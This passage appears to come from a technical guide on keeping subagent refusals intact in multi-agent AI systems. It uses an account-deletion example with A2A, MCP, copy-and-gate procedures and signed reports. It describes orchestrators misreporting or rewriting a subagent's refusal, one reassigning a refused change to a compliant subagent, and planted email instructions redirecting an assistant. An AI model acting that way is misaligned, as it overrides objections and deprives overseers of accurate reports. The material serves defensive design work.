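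A message is also the wrong place for the only copy of B's reasons. A client that loses its connection may miss status messages, and the remote agent decides which messages to keep in the task's history. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* warns developers not to rely on messages for critical information. Results belong in artifacts, so B should put its concern flag in an artifact and use the message to point there. In shortened form, B's task would look like this:

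```json
{
  "id": "retention-check",
  "contextId": "account-deletion",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_REJECTED",
    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-B-001",
      "contextId": "account-deletion",
      "taskId": "retention-check",
      "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
      "parts": [
        { "text": "I do not approve this list. See flag-B-001." }
      ]
    }
  },
  "artifacts": [
    {
      "artifactId": "flag-B-001",
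      "name": "Concern flag",
      "parts": [
        {
          "mediaType": "application/json",
          "data": {
            "kind": "full_refusal",
            "affected_items": { "count": 340, "checked": 12000 },
            "pause_dependent_work": true
          }
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The client still has to look for the flag. When it asks a remote agent for a list of tasks, the reply leaves out artifacts unless the client requests them. A monitoring program that uses this default would show that B rejected something but not why.

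A2A's extension mechanism offers a partial remedy. The operator of a remote agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes the agent's identity, abilities and address. The card can list extensions and mark them as required, and the agent must then return an error to any client that doesn't declare support for them. If B's card required a concern-flag extension, an orchestrator that didn't support it couldn't use B. Without that requirement, B might send its flag to software that ignores it. However, declared support shows only that the client's software can read the flag, and a developer can still leave the flag unused.

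### How a rejection gets lost

B's rejection reaches the orchestrator, but A2A does not require the orchestrator to report it to the manager's software. The child task can end REJECTED while the parent task ends COMPLETED, with an artifact that reads "12,000 inactive accounts removed; checks complete." Both records are valid A2A, and the manager's software normally receives only the parent's.

The protocol handles requests for permission differently. If C moves its task to AUTH_REQUIRED, the orchestrator may pass the request to its own client by moving the parent task to AUTH_REQUIRED too, and this can repeat at every level of the job. The protocol describes this optional relay but no equivalent for REJECTED, so each developer has to invent one.

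A2A also has no state that means "completed with objections". Of the six kinds of concern that a flag can express, only a full refusal and a claim of infeasibility fit REJECTED, and the state doesn't distinguish between them. An agent that has a doubt or meets an obstacle can pause its task by asking for help. A partial refusal, or a warning about finished work, will usually arrive under COMPLETED. If C deletes the accounts and then finds that some belonged to active customers, its task has the same state as a flawless deletion. A harness that checks for REJECTED but ignores flags would miss the problem.

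A2A also lets a remote agent answer a simple request with a plain message instead of a task, and Ghumare advises clients to treat that message as a complete answer. If B replies "I can't approve this list" in a plain message, there is no task state to inspect, and the refusal is again ordinary prose. For any step that includes an approval, the harness should accept only a task and treat a plain message as no approval.

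Libraries can also lose the state when they convert between versions 0.3 and 1.0, which spell it differently. Suppose a library's conversion table has no entry for "rejected" and falls back on UNSPECIFIED. UNSPECIFIED is the zero value in Protocol Buffers, the data format that defines A2A's types, and the usual conversion from Protocol Buffers to JSON omits zero values. The library would then output B's refusal as a status with no state. Ghumare's sample client stops when it receives one of the four terminal states, so a client that polls with the same test would keep waiting after the task had ended.

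The fix is to add the missing entry and make the converter raise an error on any value it doesn't recognise. A test should then convert every state, convert it back, and compare the result with the original. The receiver can also reject any message that lacks a state, since the field is required and the specification recommends doing so.

None of these safeguards would expose deliberate rewriting. An operator can sign an agent card so a client can detect changes to the agent's published description. Google Cloud lists a signature field for the card but none for tasks, messages or artifacts. An encrypted connection protects B's artifact on its way to the orchestrator, but the orchestrator can send the manager an altered copy. To sign the flag, a developer has to add the signature through an extension or a general-purpose metadata field.

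AG2 makes a rejection harder to overlook inside the client. When a task ends in REJECTED, the client raises an A2ATaskRejectedError, which interrupts the program unless the developer has written code to handle it. Failed and cancelled tasks raise their own types of error. The error includes the final task and its artifacts, so it preserves B's flag. AG2 suggests showing failed and rejected tasks to the operator. A developer can make rejections easy to overlook again by catching all three error types together and retrying, or by passing the error to the orchestrator as text to summarise.

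### A rule for the parent task

The harness can keep a parent's state consistent with its children's states by deriving it from theirs. Ordinary code should apply the rule, because an orchestrator that sets its own status can report COMPLETED whatever B did. The harness checks the table from the top and applies the first row that fits.

| Row | Situation | State of the parent task |
|---|---|---|
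| 1 | A child is REJECTED, has no readable state or raised a flag that asks for a pause, and the manager hasn't recorded a disposition | INPUT_REQUIRED, with the flag |
| 2 | A child is waiting for input or permission that only the manager can give | The child's interrupted state |
| 3 | A child is still planned or running | WORKING |
| 4 | A child that the job still needs ended as FAILED or CANCELED | FAILED |
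| 5 | The manager accepted a refusal and ended the job there | REJECTED |
| 6 | None of the above | COMPLETED, with all flags and dispositions |

In the account deletion, A's task is COMPLETED, B's is REJECTED and C's is still planned. Row 1 applies, so the parent moves to INPUT_REQUIRED and the manager's software receives B's flag. The manager decides to keep the 340 accounts and delete the rest, and the harness records that B's objection was accepted. It then starts a new task for B with the other 11,660 accounts. The parent is now WORKING under row 3.

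B approves the shorter list and C deletes the accounts on it. The new task replaced B's original one, so the job no longer needs the original. Row 6 therefore applies, and the parent ends as COMPLETED. Its record includes the refusal and the manager's decision, and its counts of 11,660 accounts deleted and 340 kept add up to 12,000.

If C runs before anyone deals with the refusal, A and C are COMPLETED, B is REJECTED, and row 1 still gives INPUT_REQUIRED. The manager may still find a backup, but only holding C's task could have prevented the deletion.

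INPUT_REQUIRED keeps the parent task open and lets the orchestrator ask the manager for the missing decision. Marking the parent REJECTED as soon as any child is would be simpler, but REJECTED is terminal, so the manager couldn't reply within the same task, and the 11,660 harmless deletions would stop along with the rest. It would also suggest that the orchestrator had declined the job. If the job runs overnight and nobody answers by a deadline, the harness should end the parent as REJECTED rather than treat the lack of a reply as approval.

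The drawback is extra interruptions. Some remote agents will reject tasks for routine reasons, such as a document in a language they don't handle. A developer can list a few such reasons in advance, in a form that code can match, and let the harness try another agent when one of them applies. The list shouldn't include refusals on legal grounds. Even when the harness tries another agent, it should keep the original rejection in the parent's record.

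Each organisation can also apply the rule only within its own system. If B delegates the register lookup to one of its own agents and that agent refuses, B's operator has to apply the same rule. Otherwise B's task may end as COMPLETED, and the manager's company cannot see that an agent refused.

### What the Model Context Protocol offers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how a model or agent uses tools and data sources, while A2A standardises how one agent delegates work to another. One job often uses both. For example, B might receive its task through A2A and then query the legal hold register through an MCP server, which is a program that provides a tool.

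In the November 2025 version of MCP, a server can report an error in two ways. A protocol error means the request itself was faulty, for example because it named a tool that doesn't exist. An ordinary result with "isError" set to true means the tool ran into a problem, such as a crashed database or a business rule that forbids the action. The specification recommends passing such results to the model so that it can correct its request and retry. This is useful when a date was badly formatted, but if C's deletion tool blocks the deletion of 340 accounts under legal hold, following the same advice could lead C to look for a request that gets through.

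The server can avoid this by returning the refusal as a normal result in a format it has declared beforehand, with one field for the decision and another for the affected accounts. MCP lets a server declare such a format but does not define a standard field for a refusal.

That version also has an experimental task feature with five states: working, input required, completed, failed and cancelled. It has no rejected state, and a task counts as failed if its tool result is marked as an error. A program that relays A2A tasks through MCP tasks would therefore have to turn B's REJECTED into "failed" and record in the result that B rejected the task.

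MCP is stronger when a server needs an answer from a person. Its elicitation feature lets the server send a question to the client application, which shows it to the user. The user can accept, decline or dismiss it, and the server receives a different reply in each case. C's deletion tool could check the register itself and prompt the manager: "340 of these accounts are under legal hold. Delete them anyway?" The question goes through the application's code, so the orchestrator can't rephrase it. However, a client that doesn't support elicitation can't show the question. A2A's INPUT_REQUIRED goes to the client that assigned the task, which in B's case is the orchestrator.

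## Delivering the flag so that the orchestrator cannot rewrite it

B's refusal reaches the orchestrator first, so the manager will see B's own words only if they arrive by some route other than the orchestrator's prose. The table compares five such routes. Whoever controls the harness or the software that displays the report can interfere with all five, so the table lists only the others who can interfere with each.

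| Route | Who else can alter the flag | Who else can withhold it | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding tool: the orchestrator may send a subagent's message on verbatim | Nobody | The orchestrator | One extra tool | The orchestrator writes a summary instead |
| Shared storage: B saves the flag in a file and passes on a reference | Any agent that can write to the file | The orchestrator, by leaving out the reference | Storage and access rules | The manager never opens the file |
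| Direct message: B's flag goes straight to the manager | The messaging service | The messaging service | Interruptions | The flag arrives without context |
| Copying: the harness puts every flag in the final report | Nobody | Nobody | Longer reports | The flag arrives after C has finished |
| Gate: the harness holds the report until every flag has a disposition | Nobody | Nobody | Waiting for the manager | The manager approves everything to release the report |

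A gate carries no text, so it has to be combined with another route. Copying is the natural choice, because the orchestrator controls neither the gate nor the copying.

### Routes that depend on the orchestrator

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, calls an orchestrator a supervisor. Its *create_forward_message_tool* describes a tool that the supervisor "can use to forward a worker message by name". The orchestrator names B, and code sends B's message to the manager without a model regenerating it. But the orchestrator decides whether to call the tool, so it can still drop B's refusal.

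The main evidence for forwarding is *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, a June 2025 LangChain benchmark by Fu-Hinthorn. Fu-Hinthorn ran 100 retail customer-service tasks on gpt-4o, adding tools and instructions from unrelated fields as distractions. A "swarm", in which subagents answered the user directly, slightly outperformed a supervisor that relayed their answers, and it used fewer tokens. Fu-Hinthorn attributes both differences to the relaying.

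LangChain's first supervisor performed poorly, but its score rose by nearly 50% after the developers removed its routing messages from the subagents' context, added the forwarding tool, and tried different names for the tool that hands over a task. Fu-Hinthorn reports that forwarding reduced paraphrasing errors but doesn't measure how much of the gain came from it. The benchmark used gpt-4o, which developers have long since replaced with stronger models, and each task needed only one subagent. It also scored success on customers' requests, so it doesn't show whether a supervisor would forward an objection to its own plan.

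When subagents save their reports to shared storage, the orchestrator no longer relays the text, but it still controls the reference to it. In a 2025 account of its research system, Anthropic recommended that subagents save their work in an external system and pass a short reference back to the lead agent, so that less information is lost between stages and long outputs aren't copied through the conversation. Saving tokens matters because multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many as chats, according to Anthropic (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*).

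Anthropic gave no measurements of the method but considered it especially suitable for structured outputs such as code and reports, which makes it a good fit for concern flags. To use it for flags, a developer should let B create files but not overwrite them, and give the orchestrator read-only access. The harness should also list every file in the flag folder in the final report. Otherwise B's refusal could remain intact in a folder that the manager doesn't know about.

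### Routes that bypass the orchestrator

A direct message is the fastest way to reach the manager, and it works even if the orchestrator crashes before writing a report. But the manager may not know that subagent B exists or what C is about to do, so the harness can add the name of the job and the next planned step to each message. Duplicates are another weakness, since three subagents that notice the same problem will send three messages.

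B shouldn't get a general email tool for sending the flag. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that reads a malicious email and follows its instruction to send private mail to an attacker. If the harness fixes the recipient and B supplies only the flag, planted text can't redirect the message.

Planted text can still reach the manager inside the flag, because verbatim delivery carries everything B wrote. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) raises this problem for CaMeL, a security system that controls which data reach an agent's tools but doesn't inspect the agent's output. A hidden instruction in a PDF could appear in a summary, and a person might act on it. Tallam and Miller propose scanning each output and displaying only those that pass. For concern flags, the scan should add a warning but never hold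 the text back, because otherwise an attacker could suppress B's refusal by getting a suspicious phrase into it.

When the harness copies flags into the report, the display software is the last place the text can change. Anthropic lets developers attach code that redacts or reformats what a person sees without changing the saved transcript. A rule meant to hide account numbers might remove the "340" from B's statement while the stored flag stays correct. Developers should test both what the manager's screen shows and what the harness stored.

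### Letting code carry the text

Security researchers already use ordinary code to move data that a model never retypes. Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system that protects agents from planted instructions. It builds on a simple procedure:

1. A tool returns a result.
2. The code stores the result in memory under a new name, such as x, and shows the model only the name.
3. The model writes x wherever it wants to pass the result to another tool.
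4. The code replaces x with the stored text just before the call.

FIDES hides only results that would otherwise restrict what the agent may do next, such as a web page that an attacker could have edited. To get a fact from hidden text, the model can query a second model that has no tools and must respond in a fixed format. CaMeL divides the work similarly. According to Tallam and Miller, one model plans from the user's request and another reads untrusted content, while code labels each value with its origin and checks every tool call against a policy.

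When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with suitable policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, it stopped every planted instruction. Without those policy checks, some attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES. Besides hiding text from the model, the code had to check what the model tried to do.

Costa and colleagues also distinguish tasks an agent can do without looking at the data from tasks where the right steps depend on the data. The harness can deliver B's flag without reading it, since it copies whatever B wrote. Revising the plan depends on the flag's contents, because the orchestrator has to know that 340 accounts must stay. The orchestrator should therefore get a read-only copy for planning, while the manager gets the stored original.

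However, a named variable doesn't guarantee delivery. In the basic procedure, the model chooses which names to use, so an orchestrator could leave B's variable out of its report, and the harness therefore has to insert the flag itself.

### The copy-and-gate procedure

The following procedure combines copying with two gates, one on the report and one on actions. It keeps three stores, and the orchestrator can write to only one of them.

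```text
STORES
  flags:        subagents' flags and the harness's own error records;
                the harness writes, the models can only read
  comments:     the orchestrator may add a comment to any flag
  dispositions: the manager writes, or a rule the manager set earlier

WHEN a report for task T arrives, or T runs out of time:
  if there is no readable concern field:
      ask the subagent once more
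  if there is still no readable concern field:
      entry = error record: "no answer on task T"
  else if the kind is "none":
      entry = nothing
  else:
      entry = exact copy of the subagent's flag
  if there is an entry:
      add it to flags
      if it blocks work: send it to the manager now
      else: record the disposition "report only" under the manager's rule
  give the orchestrator a read-only copy of the report

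BEFORE a tool call that changes anything:
  if a check that this action requires has not reported: deny
  if a blocking entry applies to this action
     and no disposition allows this exact action: deny
  otherwise: allow

WHEN the orchestrator submits its final text:
  while any entry has no disposition:
      set the job to INPUT_REQUIRED and wait for the manager
      if the deadline passes:
          set the job to REJECTED, deliver the flags, and stop
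  if the work has changed since the text was written:
      ask the orchestrator for a new text
  deliver every flag word for word, with its disposition and comments,
  followed by the orchestrator's text
```

The single repeat request follows Chen and colleagues, whose harness allowed one repair after a failed check and then failed closed. If subagents sign their reports, the harness checks the signature before it copies the flag.

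B's flag would go through the procedure like this:

1. B's report arrives with flag-B-001, a full refusal that asks for dependent work to pause. The harness stores an exact copy, sends it to the manager and gives the orchestrator a copy to read.
2. The orchestrator adds a comment, "Some of these holds may have expired," and tells C to delete all 12,000 accounts anyway.
3. C calls the deletion tool. The harness finds a blocking flag with no disposition and denies the call.
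4. The orchestrator submits "12,000 inactive accounts removed; checks complete." The harness withholds this text and sets the job to INPUT_REQUIRED.
5. The manager reads the flag and the comment, confirms that the holds are current, and accepts B's objection. The disposition allows C to delete the other 11,660 accounts once B has approved them.
6. B approves the shorter list. The harness identifies that list by its hash, so C can't use the old one, and allows the deletion.
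7. The harness asks the orchestrator for a new text, because the work has changed, and delivers this report:

```text
FLAG flag-B-001: subagent B, full refusal, severity high
"I do not approve this list. 340 of the 12,000 accounts are under
legal hold, so the company must keep them. I found no problem with
the other 11,660."
Disposition: accepted by the data manager. Keep the 340 accounts.
Orchestrator's comment: "Some of these holds may have expired."
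```

ORCHESTRATOR'S REPORT
11,660 inactive accounts removed; 340 kept under legal hold.
```

The comment in step 2 turned out to be wrong, but the orchestrator should still be able to make it. An orchestrator often knows things that a subagent doesn't, and a manager who sees both texts can judge between them. But a confident comment could lead the manager to dismiss a valid objection, so the harness labels the comment and puts it after B's statement.

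Developers can build the gate on actions with existing software. Anthropic lets them attach ordinary code to events in a run, such as before a tool call, to block dangerous operations or require human approval for actions like database writes. One of its example scripts blocks any shell command containing "rm -rf", which deletes whole folders. Matching text this way is unreliable because an agent can delete data in many other ways. It's safer for the harness to keep the database password and let C delete accounts only through a tool the harness controls.

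The gate has to list the checks each action requires, because a missing report looks much like a clean one. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that told one subagent to inspect a software package and another to install it. A rate limit interrupted the run, and the inspection result never reached the orchestrator. The second subagent installed the package, which was malicious, and the orchestrator checked only that the expected files existed.

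In the same study, the orchestrator could see a response safer than the harmful one in 66% of tasks under one harness but in only 20% under another, even when the harness had started every subagent the orchestrator requested. A harness can therefore lose objections before any model can paraphrase them.

### When a flag should stop work

A flag that only appears in the final report can come too late. Mao and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,890 tasks, each with an orchestrator and four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal. In one run, the user asked for a package called hook-manager to be installed. A subagent installed it and then checked only the list of files. Two others then found that it contained code that could collect data about the user's system and SSH, a tool for logging in to other computers. They had read-only access, so the package stayed. Copying their findings into the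 report would have warned the user only after the installation.

The benchmark's totals are consistent with this. Among tasks in which all four subagents replied and some evidence contradicted a response, the risk spread in 13% of those where the orchestrator corrected course before its first action and 57% of those where it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96% of cases. The researchers didn't assign early and late corrections at random, so the tasks with late corrections may have been harder. But the result is unsurprising for irreversible actions such as deletion.

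A stop must also apply to the action, not just to one subagent. In another run from the benchmark, a subagent refused to add an unknown address to a system file that controls where network traffic goes. The orchestrator gave the job to a second subagent, which called the change safe and made it. In the account deletion case, if the harness held only C's task, the orchestrator could start a subagent D to delete the same accounts. The harness can stop both C and D by holding the deletion tool.

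Stopping work achieves little if the orchestrator then decides what to do about the flag. When one subagent contradicted the harmful one, orchestrators still acted on the harmful response in an average of 72% of cases across 16 combinations of model and harness. Mao and colleagues also tried requiring a check before any change, using the model Minimax-M3. Under one harness, this raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds, while the harm score at the end of the run fell only from 17.6 to 17.3 out of 100. Under the two other harnesses, the harm score rose by about one point. The orchestrator could still misjudge what the check found. Copy-and-gate leaves that judgement to the manager, although the study didn't test such a design.

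Whether a flag should block work depends mostly on whether someone can undo the next step:

| Flag | Next step can't be undone | Next step can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, or a claim that the task is infeasible | Stop | Stop |
| Doubt, obstacle or warning that asks for a pause | Stop | Stop |
| Doubt, obstacle or warning that doesn't ask for a pause | Stop | Report only |

Refusals stop even reversible steps because the next task lacks a required approval. In the left-hand column, the subagent's preference makes no difference, since the subagent may not know that a permanent deletion comes next.

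A developer can reduce the number of stops by making more steps reversible. Suppose C first moves the accounts to a recycle bin and empties it after 30 days. If A isn't sure when three customers last logged in, the harness can let the move go ahead and include A's doubt in the report. The manager then has 30 days to look into it. Emptying the bin is irreversible, so the harness has to check for open flags again first.

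Stops should cover only the work that depends on the flag. If another subagent is preparing a storage-cost estimate for the same job, B's refusal is no reason to interrupt it. Stopping abruptly can also do damage. If C is halfway through moving customer records between two databases, an immediate halt could leave both incomplete, so the harness should let C finish the current batch and hold the next one.

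Every stop also takes some of the manager's attention, and reviewers who get too many flags start approving them without reading them. The manager can set rules in advance for predictable, harmless cases, and the harness should record which rule it applied. No model, including the orchestrator, should be able to add a rule.

### Comparing copies from several routes

Copy-and-gate relies on a single harness. If B runs on a law firm's servers, its flag may pass through other companies' gateways. Encrypting the connection doesn't protect the flag from a gateway that decrypts messages to route them. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending each message over several routes and comparing what arrives.

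If there are five routes, three carry the full message and its hash, and two carry only the hash. The receiver accepts the message if more than half of the five routes deliver the same hash. An attacker who controls one route can change the message and compute a matching hash, but that hash will differ from the majority's. A route that delivers nothing still counts towards the five, so the attacker can't gain a majority by blocking the others.

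In general, the sender uses *k* = 2*t* + 1 routes and sends the full message along *t* + 1 of them. The method works as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the routes (at most *t*). At least one full copy then arrives unchanged.

In tests with five routes, attacks never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two routes and always succeeded with three or more. Lun and colleagues point out that this follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that their code works. The alternative of having a model judge each message used 35 times as many tokens in one deployment and blocked up to 44% of harmless outputs in other tests.

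The harder problem is finding routes that don't fail together. Five routes through one cloud provider give no protection against that provider, but splitting them two, two and one across three providers protects against the loss of any one. All the routes in the tests shared a single backend, so the experiment doesn't show whether real routes are independent enough.

MIRROR also assumes an honest sender and receiver, so it can help the manager only if the receiver is the manager's own software. If the orchestrator is the receiver, it gets a perfect copy of B's flag and can rewrite it afterwards. With the manager's software as the receiver, B's side could send three copies of the flag, one through the orchestrator, one by direct message and one through shared storage. If the orchestrator changes 340 to 34 in its copy, the other two still agree.

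With only three routes, one dishonest route and one broken route are enough to prevent a majority. MIRROR then rejects the message, but an attacker would want a concern flag to be rejected. The manager's software should instead show every version that arrived and keep C on hold. Where the two organisations can manage cryptographic keys, Lun and colleagues recommend signatures, which expose a change even on a single route.

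### Flags from nested orchestrators

A subagent can also act as an orchestrator. Suppose B gives the register lookup to its own subagent, B1, and B1 notices that last night's update of the legal hold register failed. New holds may be missing, so there could be more than 340. B now has to pass on a flag that it didn't write and that casts doubt on its own answer.

Losses compound when each level summarises the one below. If every level kept 90% of the concerns it received, 81% would survive two levels and 73% would survive three. These figures are illustrative. The benchmark by Mao and colleagues doesn't measure losses across multiple levels, because it allowed only one level of delegation.

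When one harness runs every level, it can collect B1's flag directly, so B doesn't have to pass it on. In Anthropic's product, subagents can start further subagents, and each message from a subagent includes an identifier for the tool call that started it. A developer can use these identifiers to trace B1's flag to B's task and hold everything that depends on that task. Developers can also limit how deeply subagents nest, or turn nesting off, which is simplest when a job doesn't need it.

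When B belongs to the law firm, the firm's harness has to send up, unchanged, every flag raised at its own level and every flag it received from below. Each flag keeps its original author and identifier. If B repeats B1's concern in its own flag, it should cite the identifier of B1's flag so that the manager doesn't mistake one problem for two.

B may add a comment, such as "The update has now run, and I have repeated the lookup," but it can't close the flag. A lawyer at the firm could record a disposition, because the firm is responsible for B's work. That disposition should be sent with the flag, and the manager's rules can determine whether it is enough to release C.

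Confidentiality can prevent the firm from forwarding a flag in full. For example, B1's evidence might name other clients in the same register. B1 should then write a statement that is safe to share and put the confidential evidence in a separate file. The firm's harness can forward the statement unchanged, along with the file's hash. The manager learns that the register may be out of date, and the firm can later show an authorised reviewer the evidence B1 relied on.

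## Signing subagent reports

Copying B's flag straight into the final report works as long as one trusted harness holds every copy. But B may run on a law firm's servers, or the flag may sit in storage for months before an auditor opens it. The manager's company then needs to check that the text hasn't changed, no matter who has handled it. A signature allows that check, provided the orchestrator can't use the signing key.

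### From report to verified report

Signing and checking B's report takes five steps:

1. The harness adds the task's identifier and a nonce to the report. A nonce is a random value that the harness uses only once, and every task gets a new one.
2. Code converts the report to a canonical form, so that the same content always gives the same bytes.
3. A signing program computes a signature over those bytes with B's private key, which no model ever sees.
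4. The manager's software checks the signature with B's public key, and checks that the task and nonce are the ones the harness issued.
5. If any check fails, the harness fails closed and holds the work that depends on B.

The canonical form is necessary because programs can write the same JSON record in many ways. Reordering the fields or adding a space after each colon breaks the signature without changing the meaning. Chen and colleagues avoided this by sorting the field names, removing optional spaces and encoding the text as UTF-8. Their method needs extra rules for records that contain decimal fractions. A simpler alternative is to store the exact bytes that were signed and send them with the report. Both ends should also reject a record that contains the same field twice. If "affected" appears once with 340 and once with 0, two programs may read different numbers from the same validly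 signed record.

The nonce prevents the orchestrator from reusing an old report. Suppose B approved another list of accounts last month. The orchestrator could attach that approval to this month's job, and its signature would still be valid, but it would fail the check because it contains last month's nonce. An approval should also include the hash of the list that B examined, because otherwise the orchestrator could substitute a different list within the same task.

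With a shortened report and nonce, the check works like this:

```text
SIGNED BY B'S SIDE
{"affected":340,"kind":"full_refusal","nonce":"9c41e07b",
"statement":"340 accounts are under legal hold.","task":"retention-check"}

RECEIVED UNCHANGED
signature: valid      task and nonce: match      result: deliver

RECEIVED AFTER THE ORCHESTRATOR CHANGED 340 TO 34
{"affected":34,"kind":"full_refusal","nonce":"9c41e07b",
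"statement":"34 accounts are under legal hold.","task":"retention-check"}
signature: INVALID    task and nonce: match      result: hold C's task
```

(The real canonical form has no line breaks.) The failed check doesn't show which characters changed or who changed them. The harness should look for the original in its own store or ask B's operator to resend it. If neither has a copy, the manager should see the altered text with a clear warning, because even a damaged refusal is a reason to check the legal hold register.

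The manager's software must also display the text it verified. If it checks an attached record but shows the orchestrator's paraphrase, the manager may read "34 accounts" next to a valid-signature mark.

The harness can also use the nonces to detect missing reports, because it issues one nonce for each task and can treat any that doesn't come back as a failed check.

### A shared secret or a pair of keys

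The two main ways to protect a report are a hash-based message authentication code (HMAC) and a signature made with a key pair. HMAC combines the text with a secret key to produce a short tag. The receiver computes the tag again with the same key and compares the two. Ed25519 is a widely used scheme for key-pair signatures.

| | HMAC with one shared key | Ed25519 with a key pair for each agent |
|---|---|---|
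| Who can verify B's report | Anyone who has the secret key | Anyone who has B's public key |
| Who can forge it | Anyone who can verify it | Only someone with B's private key |
| Whether it distinguishes B from A | No | Yes |
| What a thief can do with a leaked key | Forge reports from every agent | Forge B's reports |
| Repair after a leak | Replace the key everywhere | Withdraw B's public key and issue a new pair |

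HMAC is enough when only the harness that makes the records needs to check them. It fails when the parties might later disagree about them. If the law firm and the manager's company share a key, the firm can say that the company forged B's refusal, and the tag can't settle the dispute because either could have computed it.

The choice between HMAC and Ed25519 doesn't affect which alterations the check detects. Chen and colleagues used a single HMAC key in their experiments, then signed all 832 stored records again with Ed25519 and repeated the checks. Both schemes accepted the same 654 records and rejected the same 178.

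Separate keys limit the damage from a leak only if the company stores them separately. If one file holds the private keys of A, B and C, whoever steals the file can sign for all of them. A harness can reduce the damage by creating a new key pair for each run and deleting the private key afterwards, but it has to keep the public key for as long as anyone may need to check the report.

A leaked signing key also casts doubt on old reports, because a thief can sign a new text and date it last year. The company then needs independent evidence of when each signature existed, such as a timestamp from an outside service. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) includes such timestamps in the design of a system, still under construction, that checks agents' tool calls against signed permissions. The person who granted a permission withdraws it by signing a revocation. The enforcing program won't act if its list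 of revocations is too old, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking updates. *Mandato* reports no test results.

### Replacing a signature algorithm

Ed25519 may need replacing. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They didn't name the affected algorithms.

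Three days earlier the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, had urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its advisory asked them to look for several older algorithms, including EdDSA, the family that contains Ed25519. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers from this list that Ed25519 is probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) calls the list inconclusive because the agency's earlier guidance already specified other algorithms. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) also cautions that an algorithm isn't insecure just because the NSA doesn't recommend it.

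Developers can build new systems without settling this dispute by using ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard that Valsorda recommends. It also uses key pairs, so the comparison with HMAC still applies. If a company must keep records for years, each one should name its algorithm, and the company should sign or timestamp old records again with the new algorithm before anyone can forge the old signatures. The receiver should accept only algorithms on its own list, because otherwise an attacker could forge a record that names a broken algorithm.

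### Why the orchestrator's process shouldn't hold the key

The key has to stay out of prompts because a model could be tricked into revealing it. Chen and colleagues tested every byte they sent to a model to confirm that the key never appeared, but a model can still misuse a key without seeing it.

If the orchestrator runs in a process that also contains the signing function, it can rewrite B's refusal as "approved, 0 accounts" and the process will sign the new text. The manager's software will find a valid signature, but that proves only that the report came from the orchestrator's process, which the manager already knew. Encrypting the key file wouldn't help, because the process can decrypt it whenever it needs to sign.

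The signing program should therefore run separately and receive B's output directly from the call to B's model. It should have no function that signs a text on the orchestrator's request. The orchestrator's account must also be unable to read the signing program's files or memory, so it cannot have administrator rights.

Public keys don't need to be secret, but they do need protection from substitution. If the manager's software takes B's public key from the orchestrator's report, the orchestrator can generate its own key pair, sign the altered text and present the new public key as B's. The manager's software should get the key from B's operator in advance and store it where the orchestrator can't change it. Chen and colleagues' design also fixes the signer's public key in advance.

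Signatures can also strengthen the gate on C's deletion tool. In Racioppi's design, tools accept connections only from a separate program that checks signed permissions. In the account deletion example, such a program could reject C's request unless the request included B's signed approval of that exact list.

The manager's decisions need signatures as well. Otherwise the orchestrator could leave B's flag intact and add a false decision, such as "overruled by the data manager". In Racioppi's design, the person who grants a permission signs it, and the permission specifies which actions need a person's confirmation. An agent that passes its permission to another agent can narrow it but can't remove the confirmation requirement.

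### A test of signed handoffs

Chen and colleagues tested how much signing helps in *Signed but Not Safe*, published in November 2026. In their tests, the orchestrator signed a user's requirements before passing them down. They did not test signed objections passed up.

The researchers wrote 48 fictional requests about computer access, payments and new suppliers. Each required the agents to choose values for three settings. In one request, switching on a security review meant a supplier's remote access had to stay off. Every request contained two binding requirements, preferences that conflicted with them, a withdrawn draft rule and some irrelevant background.

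Only the orchestrator read the request. It wrote a handoff, which went through a relay to two workers and a merger. Each worker proposed values for its own settings, and the merger combined the proposals into a final decision. In versions with a check, the merger could repair a failed decision once. If the repaired decision also failed, the system stopped without a decision.

Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of handoff:

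- free text, with no check;
- JSON, with no check;
- JSON, with a second model checking the decision;
- an unsigned list, in which each item paired a quotation from the request with a formula that code could test;
- the same kind of list with a signature;
- a signed list that the researchers filled in correctly themselves, to remove the orchestrator's errors.

They tested each kind under five conditions. In one, nothing interfered. In two others, the relay either shortened the handoff to 120 words or altered a requirement, for example by making it "only advisory". In the last two, a false notice appeared in a tool result that either a worker or the merger read. They did 1,440 runs in total with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table shows how often the system made an unsafe decision, meaning one that broke at least one of the user's requirements.

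| Handoff | No interference | Relay shortens | Relay alters | False notice to worker | False notice to merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| JSON | 56.2% | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| JSON with model checker | 18.8% | 16.7% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Unsigned list | 14.6% | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed list | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
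| Signed list, correct requirements | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average rate of unsafe decisions across the three attacks fell from 69.4% with JSON to 9.0% with signed lists. The signature accounts for only part of that fall. Signed and unsigned lists did equally well except when the relay altered a requirement, where the unsafe rate was 0% with signed lists and 79.2% with unsigned ones. Without a signature, the code tested the decision against the forged requirement and passed it. The rest of the improvement came from testing decisions in code, which helped even when nobody attacked the system.

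The 0% was certain in advance because any change to signed text makes the check fail, and Chen and colleagues treat it as a sanity check. The signature revealed the alteration but couldn't restore the original requirement, so the system stopped in 97.9% of those runs. In the others, the orchestrator hadn't produced a usable list.

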